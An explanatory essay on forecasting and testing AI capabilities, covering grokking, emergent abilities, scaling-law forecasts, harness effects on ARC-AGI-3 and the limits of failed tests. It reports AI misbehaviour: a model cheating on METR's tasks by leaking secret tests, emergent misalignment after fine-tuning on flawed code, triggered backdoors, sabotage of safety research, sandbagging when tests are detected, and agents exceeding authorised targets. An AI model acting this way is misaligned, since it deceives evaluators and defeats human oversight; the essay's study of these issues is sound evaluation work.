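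| Ordinary prompt | Nothing | After about 8,000 steps in some runs, not at all in others |
| Internal intervention | Strengthens the component for "blue" inside the network | After about 6,000 steps in every run |
| Overprompting | Makes the colour in the prompt bluer, for example from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7) in red, green and blue | After about 6,000 steps in every run |

Neither of the last two methods worked much before 6,000 steps. This makes the result more convincing, because a stronger signal for blue should have worked earlier too if it simply turned any picture blue. The team also took the part of the final model that reads the prompt and put it into earlier copies of the model. In runs where ordinary prompts eventually worked, those copies began to draw small blue circles at about the same point in training as the other two methods began to work. So the model learned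 last to connect the prompt to something it could already draw.

A test on photographs of celebrities gave a similar result. The team withheld pictures of women wearing hats from training, and in two million training steps the model never learned to produce one from an ordinary prompt. When the team intervened inside the model, its accuracy began to rise at around 500,000 steps.

"Hidden" is a strong word for the ability in the first experiment, because overprompting needs no access to the weights and a tester who tried a few bluer colours would have found it. The experiment shows that testing with one fixed prompt can miss an ability for thousands of steps, or for an entire run. Park and colleagues only hypothesise that generative models in general have such abilities. They acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from artificial pictures, and that real concepts are often related in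 more complicated ways than colour and size.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns that internal interventions can push a network into states it never reaches by itself, and so activate pathways it doesn't normally use. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this on language models in which they had planted pathways that stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt. An automated method then searched for interventions that gave the expected answer. On a task about gender, between 81% and 100% of the successful interventions depended mainly on certain kinds of planted pathway.

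This matters more for Park and colleagues' claim that the model had already separated colour from size internally than for their claim about what it could do, since it did draw small blue circles, whichever pathway it used. Overprompting supports the claim about separation because it changes only the input, though a bluer prompt may also lie outside what the model had seen.

Some of the same researchers have since explained part of the result mathematically. In *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2024) replaced the pictures with points in space and trained simple networks to return each point unchanged. Their equations reproduce the order of learning, with stronger and more varied signals learned first. The equations also predicted that, during training, a model could move towards the right answer for an unseen combination,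 then away from it, then back. When the team trained a diffusion model to test this, its accuracy rose, fell and rose again.

*Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) describes another way to miss an ability. Language models that learned from the results of interventions could tell which of two variables caused the other in 41 of 50 cases. When observed correlations were also available, the score fell to 18, and the models reversed cause and effect in 19 of the other cases. Removing the correlations at test time immediately brought the ability back. This supports the idea that a model can have an ability and not use it, though it doesn't repeat Park and colleagues' test of when an ability first appears.

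### A network whose algorithm researchers recovered

Park and colleagues found out what their models could do without working out how every part contributed. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines how a smaller network works in much more detail. The network learned to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 100 and 20, the sum is 120, so the answer is 7.

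The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all of those pairs right but did badly on the rest, as you would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

The team found that the network adds by rotation. Imagine a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks. If you turn the hand by 100 marks and then by 20, it passes the top once and stops at 7, so the dial takes care of the remainder. The network uses five such dials at once. On dial *k*, each unit turns the hand by *k* marks, and the five values of *k* are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. To score a possible answer *c* for the inputs *a* and *b*, it adds up terms of the form

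cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for the five dials. If *c* is the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so every cosine is 1. If the dials count equally, the right answer scores 5. An answer that is one too high or too low scores about −2. A single dial would be less reliable, because some wrong answer would always score 0.998 on it, almost the same as the right one.

Nanda and colleagues checked this by altering the network. When they removed any of the five frequencies from its output, its performance got much worse. When they kept only those frequencies, its loss fell by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in one layer with the formulas predicted by the explanation, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

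Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could look for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They measured how well each copy did using only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training data with those frequencies removed.

| Epochs | What happens inside the network | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training pairs | Low |
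| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation algorithm gradually forms | Low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers disappear | Rises to nearly 100% |

Training included weight decay, which steadily pushes the weights to be smaller. The rotation algorithm solves the task with smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favoured it and eventually removed the memorised answers, which had been reducing accuracy on unseen pairs. The jump in accuracy came from this removal, after the network had built the algorithm over about 8,000 epochs.

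Researchers worked out the network's algorithm, which nobody had programmed into it, by patiently studying its weights. Anyone who knows the formula can predict the trained network's output for any pair of numbers without running it. Fung's program likewise became easy to predict once he had a proof.

Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when such a jump will come. Their measures depend on the five frequencies, which they found by studying the finished network, so nobody could have used these measures to watch the first run as it happened. They also say the analysis took a great deal of manual work, and that the measures apply only to small networks on this particular task.

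Even for this task, an explanation of one network may not fit another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that networks learned different mechanisms when earlier researchers changed the training settings. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a theory of how the frequencies arise from random starting weights in a two-layer network and why the network memorises first. This is a step towards predicting what a network will learn, but mathematicians already understood this task completely.

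Park and colleagues distinguish their result from grokking. In the addition network, the algorithm formed gradually while the test score stayed low. In their image models, the ability seemed to appear suddenly, even when they looked for it with interventions. The image models also had to combine concepts in a way absent from training, while the addition network was answering new questions of a familiar kind.

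### What researchers can predict by looking inside

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained networks. For large models, it mostly explains behaviour that someone has already seen. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which trace the intermediate steps between a particular prompt and the model's response. Willison (2025) notes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the same prompt in three languages used similar circuits, or groups of connected components. According to a reader's Alignment Forum comment on Anthropic's post about the work, when the model writes a rhyme, it chooses the last word of the line first and then finds a sentence that leads to it.

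People could not have discovered these things about how the model works just by reading its poems. But each graph starts from a response the model has already given. It may suggest a prediction, such as that a model with shared circuits will answer correctly in French after learning a fact in English, but researchers then have to test that prediction on new prompts. The graphs also only partially reveal the steps a model took, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

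*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) tests prediction directly on many small networks trained to classify strings of brackets. A network could get a perfect score on the training data by checking either that there were as many opening brackets as closing ones or that every bracket was properly paired. The two rules disagree about a string such as "())(", which has two brackets of each kind but in an order that prevents proper pairing.

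The researchers examined the inside of each network using only familiar strings and tried to predict which rule it would apply to unfamiliar ones. Networks with a certain kind of internal structure usually applied the pairing rule. In one version of the experiment, however, disabling that structure didn't change how the networks treated unfamiliar strings, so the structure helped predict the rule but didn't carry it out.

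*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) has a similar gap. It reports that a language model that uses many of the same units for two ways of writing a problem is more likely to succeed at both. The researchers have no theory of why this works or when it should fail, and they don't know what computation the shared units perform. Their method helps a tester predict whether a model will succeed at a task the tester has already chosen. Nanda and colleagues' analysis goes further by specifying the answer to every possible input, but only for one small network.

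Predictions like these are also a good test of the explanations. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) argues that an explanation checked only on the data that produced it can give an illusion of understanding, and that a real mechanism should predict behaviour when the data changes. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes using a model's internal signals to find inputs on which it is likely to fail, then testing it on them. This would help with abilities and faults that existing tests don't cover, but most of the work remains to be done.

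*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a new copy of research Anthropic first released in 2024, had already expressed the hope that interpretability could serve as a "test set for safety", which developers could use to check whether a model that behaves well in training will also behave well in use. The study offers two encouraging signs. First, researchers used only text to find patterns of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that stood for particular concepts, but the same patterns also responded to images. Second, a pattern often responded both to abstract discussion of its concept and to concrete examples. The pattern for security flaws, for instance, responded to discussion of them and to code that contained one. Anthropic calls the evidence very preliminary and warns readers not to infer too much from it.

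### Whether abilities appear suddenly in larger models

The addition network's jump came during one training run, but a larger dispute concerns jumps between models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. In typical examples, scores were no better than chance up to a certain model size and then rose sharply.

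Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers scored the tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that accuracy and exact matching give no credit for an answer that is nearly right, while the underlying probabilities often improve smoothly. For example, suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and its errors on different steps are independent. If its accuracy on each step is *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰.

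| Accuracy on each step | Average steps correct | Whole task correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Between the second and fourth rows, accuracy on each step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, and success on the whole task rises more than fivefold. A model in the first row gets half the steps right but would probably look incapable, because on a test of 100 such tasks it would have about a 90% chance of failing them all. As with bubble sort, the choice of measure matters.

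Giving partial credit doesn't make the jump in the last column any less important to someone who needs all ten steps done correctly, whether to balance accounts or to attack a computer network. But a researcher who had measured the accuracy of each step could have used the calculation to predict the jump, at least if the errors really were independent.

The choice of measure doesn't explain every jump in performance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, cite Schaeffer and colleagues as finding that 8% of the tests with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, still had them under other measures. Zhao and colleagues attribute jumps to the random choices made at the start of training. Developers usually train only one model of each size, so they can't see how much another run would have differed.

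Researchers trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 networks of each size, differing only in their random starting point and the order of the data. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The share in the successful group grew gradually as network size increased.

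This can look like a jump in ability. Suppose successful runs score 90% and the others score zero, and the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Average scores then rise steadily, from 18% to 36%, 54% and 72%. But a developer who trains one model of each size might see scores of 0%, 0%, 90% and 90%, and conclude that models gain the ability at the third size. With different luck, the scores might be 0%, 90%, 0% and 90%.

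The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain them. But the results don't fully support Wei and colleagues' account. The smallest networks never succeeded, so the task required a minimum size, but some networks succeeded well below the size at which most did.

Evidence from a larger language model is less direct, because training one from scratch hundreds of times would be too expensive. The team instead took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion weights, replaced some of its final components with random ones and trained it further, 80 times for each mix of training data. When multiple-choice questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored close to zero because the models failed to answer in the required format. At 10%, the runs split into two groups. When the share was above 20%, every run scored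 around or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. A version three times as large reached that level in every run with a 10% share. Because all these runs shared most of their earlier training, their results may vary more or less than those of completely separate runs.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined when abilities appear during training. It used existing language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten separate runs of each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Every run at the two largest sizes learned the task, but some smaller models never did. When a model learned it varied randomly between runs of the same size, but larger models learned it earlier on average.

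The probability that a model assigned to the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between two saved copies. Probability is a continuous measure, so the rise wasn't caused by a pass/fail cutoff. But later in training the copies were saved 1,000 steps apart, so a rise between two of them could have taken up to 1,000 steps.

The team traced the rise to attention patterns, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier word or number. When they copied the patterns of 16 components from just after the rise into the model from just before it, most of the ability appeared. This shows what the earlier model lacked, but it isn't evidence that the earlier model already had the ability, because the patterns came from a model that had learned more. Park and colleagues' overprompting is better evidence that a model already has an ability, since it adds nothing the model learned later.

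Researchers have also tried to forecast abilities from loss. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models that predict text equally well tend to have the same abilities, even when those abilities would have been hard to know in advance. Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggest that this relationship can't be exact. The training losses of their 80 runs formed a single group even where the scores on multiple-choice questions formed two. *Small-Scale Experiments* also reports an estimate that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale, and that better measures reduce the irregularity without removing it.

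### Forecasting from models that score near zero

In the first row of the ten-step table, small models score so low that there is no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem by giving the models hints, such as part of a worked solution. Accuracy then rises smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that get almost nothing right without it.

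In its simplest form, their law for accuracy is

σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

*C* is the model's size or the computing power used to train it, counted in powers of ten, and *H* is the amount of help. The S-shaped function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because *C* and *H* are added, a hint has the same effect as making the model larger by a certain factor. The full version also lets accuracy level off above 0 at the low end and below 1 at the high end.

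Here is a made-up case in which β₁ is 2, β₂ is 8 and β₃ is −47.

| Training computation | No hint | Half the help | Full help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.01% | 0.7% | 27% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.1% | 5% | 73% |
| 10²³ | 27% | 95% | 99.9% |

In the first column, the two smaller models both appear to perform very poorly. The last column shows how much the model gains from ten times as much computation, and comparing columns shows how much computation has the same effect as a hint. A researcher who has only the first two rows can therefore estimate the 27% in the third row.

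On a set of school mathematics problems, van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast the accuracy of one trained with 1,000 times as many. For this forecast, the hint came from a stronger model that had seen the solutions and influenced the choice of each word. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the real accuracy, 25.9%, while a standard scaling law fitted to the same small models missed by 13 points. Across several families of models and three sets of problems, their method had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard method.

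This is strong evidence against treating a jump as unpredictable just because small models score zero. But the larger models already existed, so the researchers were testing whether the method could recover known results. Their main comparison also excluded cases in which every model in a family scored zero, which are the ones a developer would most like to forecast. And the method needs someone to choose the task and supply a correct solution or a stronger model as a source of hints, so it can't reveal an ability nobody has thought to test.

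## Forecasts and tests of AI systems compared with what they could do

Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to recover scores that other people had already measured. It's harder to forecast a result that doesn't exist yet. Developers and professional forecasters have often tried, and they have predicted overall performance better than particular abilities. The scores used to check forecasts also depend on how people run the test. In September 2026, one AI model scored 62.7% on a set of games with one software setup around it and 99.9% with another.

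### What people forecast well

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argues that a language model's overall loss is easier to predict than its performance on a particular task, just as a seasonal average is easier to predict than the weather on any one day. The loss averages the model's errors over a huge variety of text, so it falls smoothly as models grow. A single task is a tiny part of that average, and performance on it can change quickly. For example, OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion weights was correct 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was correct 80% of the time. Scoring that gives no partial credit can exaggerate such a jump.

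Ganguli and colleagues also described a source of surprise unrelated to a model's size. People can type anything into a language model, so an ability may stay unknown until someone happens to ask for it. The makers of *AI Dungeon* adapted GPT-3 solely for fantasy role-playing, but players soon got it to discuss any topic they liked.

OpenAI put the predictable part to the test with GPT-4. Shortly after the training run began, it forecast the model's final loss with a scaling law fitted to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth as much computation. The curve had the form

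L = aCᵇ + c

Here *L* is the loss and *C* is the amount of computation. The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as *C* grows, and *c* is the loss that no amount of computation would remove. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the forecast was accurate. It also reported that GPT-4 reversed a trend on one task, where larger models had been doing worse at judging whether a bet was wise by its odds instead of its outcome.

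Extrapolation has worked for a broad measure of ability too. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from dozens of standard tests (benchmarks) into a Capabilities Index. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and adding 15 points a year to that gives 166 for September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release that month, scored 167.

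The line may have stayed straight partly because outsiders can test only the models they have access to. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research and published its findings in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate includes unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one step up. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

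### Forecasts of particular scores

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel what the best AI model would score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

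A reader's comment on the Institute's post suggests that this error was smaller than the several years it appears to be. The set had only 15 problems. At the time of the survey, the four best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' 14% amounts to about two problems, and a model with a 14% chance of solving each problem independently would solve five or more about one time in 20. The experts were wrong about the score, but that is only moderate evidence that they misjudged how good the models were.

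Other forecasting records are mixed. The Institute had already found that experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) underestimated progress on three older benchmarks. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found that the median forecast was right or fairly close on four of five benchmarks. The median forecast was 20 percentage points too low on the fifth, Cybench, which tests computer-security skills. Epoch AI's review suggests that some forecasters relied on how hard Cybench seemed instead of extending the trend in its scores.

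Forecasters can also expect too much. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares popular forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models could finish with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. He attributes part of the gap to benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark.

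METR's latest tests, published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), give this some support. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that models were still weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A forecaster who extended the trend in coding scores could therefore be right about coding and still overestimate how well models would do the rest of an AI researcher's work.

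### A side effect of training that surprised researchers

The forecasters knew which test they were forecasting, but Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit, came across a behaviour they hadn't thought to look for. They were studying whether language models can describe their own tendencies.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further on a small, specialised dataset. The dataset contained 6,000 requests for computer code, each with a reply that had an unlabelled security flaw. When the researchers asked the resulting model to rate its own alignment, or how well it matched human values, it gave itself 40 out of 100. So they asked it some ordinary questions. The model praised the Nazis, and it suggested that a user who was tired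 of her husband bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on one selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

They then varied the training data to find out what mattered.

| Training data | Misbehaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Flawed code that the user didn't ask for | Yes |
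| The same code without the flaws | No |
| Flawed code that the user wanted for a security class | Mostly no |
| Flawed code only when a trigger appears in the request | Only when the trigger appears |
| Lists of numbers with evil associations, such as 666 | Yes |

The flaws in the code can't be the whole cause, because training on them did much less harm when the user had requested them. Owain Evans, who directs Truthful AI, discusses an explanation in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. A language model plays the part of an assistant, and in the training data that assistant secretly gives dangerous code to a naive user. A generally malicious character fits this behavior better than one who is kind except when writing Python. OpenAI later found activity inside models that corresponded to such a "misaligned persona". Evans stresses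 that nobody has a full explanation.

The code examples contained nothing about Nazis or husbands, so the behaviour was unwritten. There is also better evidence than usual that it was unpredicted. Before publishing, the team described several possible results to AI safety researchers and asked how surprising each would be, without revealing which were real. The researchers rated the real results "highly surprising", according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. Most stories about digital evolution rely on what experimenters remember expecting, but these researchers gave their ratings before they knew the outcome. The survey was small, though, and a rating of surprise is less exact than a probability.

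The effect may have been foreseeable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded the activity inside models as they read the test questions, before any narrow fine-tuning. These recordings partly predicted how well aligned the answers to each question would be after it. But someone would have had to suspect the effect before making the recordings.

Researchers are less sure how large the effect is. A team at Imperial College London fine-tuned models on bad medical advice and similar data, and got malicious answers 40% of the time. Evans reports that weaker models were less affected by flawed code. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models on thirteen datasets and found no clear relationship between model size and the effect. It also warns that a single misalignment rate depends on the questions, the AI model that judges the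 answers, and the score that counts as misaligned.

*Position* (2026) reports fine-tuning models on two sets of data with no malicious content, one expressing aesthetic preferences and the other scatological ones. 5.88% and 4.52% of the coherent answers were misaligned by the usual scoring, about the same as other researchers had found after fine-tuning on flawed code. So a rate of 5% doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to be malicious. Researchers need to compare it with the rate after harmless but unusual training, which serves as a null model.

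Similar effects have appeared in more realistic settings. When Anthropic let a version of its model Claude learn to cheat on coding tasks during otherwise standard training, the model developed other bad behaviours, including attempts to sabotage safety research. Evans also describes "helpful-only" models, which Anthropic had trained to answer every request so that it could measure dangerous abilities without refusals interfering. These models had some unintended misalignment.

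### Why one model can get several scores

Elicitation means using prompts, tools, extra training or computing time to bring out what a model can do. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave a set of arithmetic word problems to a model that OpenAI's customers could already use. The model got 17.7% right, but 78.7% when the researchers added the words "Let's think step by step" before its answer. Its weights were the same both times, so anyone who had tested it only the first way would have badly underestimated its ability to solve such problems.

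Today's models usually reason in steps without being told to, but their scores can still depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and tools and manages its memory. A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and their score depends on how few moves they need compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

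| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long. Keeping the reasoning mattered more than the amount, since Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The best run also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

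OpenAI had investigated the problem in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two OpenAI employees explain that the harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same conclusion.

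The right number depends on what someone wants to know. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under equal conditions, and thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the games that way. But OpenAI uses the two extra features in its own products and offers them to software developers, so the 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do for its users.

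Comparing two models' scores is misleading when the models ran in different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, claims to have raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. If others confirm this, some of the apparent gap between models came from differences between their harnesses.

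METR ran into a different problem when it tested Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed part of the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

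| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The figure in the first row follows METR's standard method, but it may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. The figure in the last row gives Sol credit for programming work that it avoided doing. Leaving out the attempts in which Sol cheated left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why that interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

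A model's honest attempts can also be hard to measure once it solves the hardest tasks in the set. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, which makes it hard to tell whether the model was ahead of the trend.

### What a failed test rules out

If Astra finishes a game, it is able to do so with that harness, but testers have to check that the success is real. Sol's cheating shows that it could find hidden answers, which is a different ability from the one METR wanted to measure. Luck can also mislead testers. METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the apparent gains from two of them were random noise.

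A genuine success settles whether the ability is there. A failure shows only that this test did not bring it out. Repeating the test helps, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of succeeding on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it fails 100 times in a row is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

This equals 0.05 when *p* is about 0.03. If the true rate were above 3%, the chance of seeing no successes would be below 5%, so 3% is the 95% upper limit. For any large number of trials *n*, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

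A success rate below a limit of 3% can still produce many successes. A model that succeeds in 1% of tries has a 37% chance of failing 100 trials in a row, yet it would succeed about 100 times in 10,000 uses. Tests can miss bad behaviour in the same way. If a model misbehaves 5.9% of the time, a tester who asked it ten questions would see nothing wrong more than half the time, and would need about 50 questions for a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once.

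The trials are often less independent than they look. Suppose a tester gives a model ten tasks and lets it try each one ten times. If the model either always succeeds at a given task or always fails, the 90 repeat attempts add no information. The tester has run only ten independent trials, and the upper limit on the share of such tasks that the model can do is 26%.

The limit also applies only to the set-up that the tester used. Betley and colleagues' model with a trigger behaved normally whenever the trigger was absent. A million questions without the trigger would put a very tight limit on misbehaviour in those conditions but none on what the model does when someone uses the trigger, just as 63 correct sums didn't restrict what Wolfram's machine did with the next number. Likewise, after 100 failures with a plain prompt, the 3% limit doesn't cover the same model with a better prompt or harness.

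In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's test agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, acted together in ways the company had not foreseen. OpenAI has since built a test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. It reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and that Astra never did. Astra's result puts only an upper limit on its true rate. This limit is lower the more times OpenAI ran the test, and it holds only for similar situations.

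### What evaluators do about it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and drawing on more than 100 experts, calls this problem the evaluation gap. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes its warning that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk". The warning covers both overestimates and underestimates, so it fits both Naam's complaint and the low scores on ARC-AGI-3. According to Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*, the report also finds that reliable safety testing before release has become harder.

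Some models can tell a test from ordinary use and change their behaviour, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes. A model might then do badly on purpose. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI model to check GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. The review helped METR conclude that this was unlikely, and also caught many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR also had OpenAI fill in an assurance checklist to make sure that nothing about the model or its training made the results misleading.

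Evaluators also try to get more than one version of a model and more than one way to run it. For Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, access to the raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding harness. Helpful-only models serve a similar purpose, because a model's refusal to answer a question about explosives doesn't show that it lacks the knowledge.

Another precaution is to leave a safety margin. When METR judged in 2025 that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose certain serious risks, its judgment also covered further incremental development of similar models. A later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had an estimated time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350. METR considered this in line with the trend and called the model a low-risk improvement. A margin has to allow for better elicitation as well as new models. Changing two settings tripled Sol's score on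 the public ARC-AGI-3 games, so a margin probably needs to cover more than a threefold improvement.

Testing after release can catch what earlier tests missed. Kinniment and colleagues' evaluations in November covered public models, and ARC Prize now plans to publish scores from both harnesses. Later testers can also use the prompts and tools that users have discovered since the release. But their tests come too late to prevent a release, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are on thousands of computers.

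When no single test is good enough, evaluators combine several kinds of evidence. METR concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, even though it didn't trust any of its three time horizons. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. This was reasonable, but a trend is less reassuring once progress departs from it, as METR's later investigation suggests happened at Anthropic. METR also points out that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, so people should not treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

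### Whether humility makes every test useless

If testers can blame every failure on poor elicitation, no test result can be evidence that a model lacks an ability. A developer who accepted this would have no reason to run tests, since each one could only confirm that the model was dangerous or leave the question unresolved.

Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* explained in January 2025 that companies justified releases by arguing that their models were unable to do dangerous things, with low test scores as evidence. Buck Shlegeris, who studies evaluations, predicted that such arguments would fail within a year. His prediction was too early for at least one ability, because 17 months later METR was still making this kind of argument about Sol's ability to automate research.

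A better answer to the objection is that a tester can stay humble about what a model can do and still learn more from some failures than from others. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some ability. If a thorough test would reveal the ability 90% of the time when it was present, a failure lowers that chance to about 4%. If a hasty test would reveal it only 20% of the time, a failure lowers the chance only to about 26%.

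It is hard to know how thorough a test is, but testers can try it on a model with a known hidden behaviour, such as Betley and colleagues' model with a trigger. If testers who haven't been told the trigger can't bring out the misbehaviour, their methods would probably miss similar behaviour in a new model. If they find various planted behaviours nine times out of ten, their failure to find one in another model is stronger evidence that it isn't there, though an ability that nobody planted may be harder to find.

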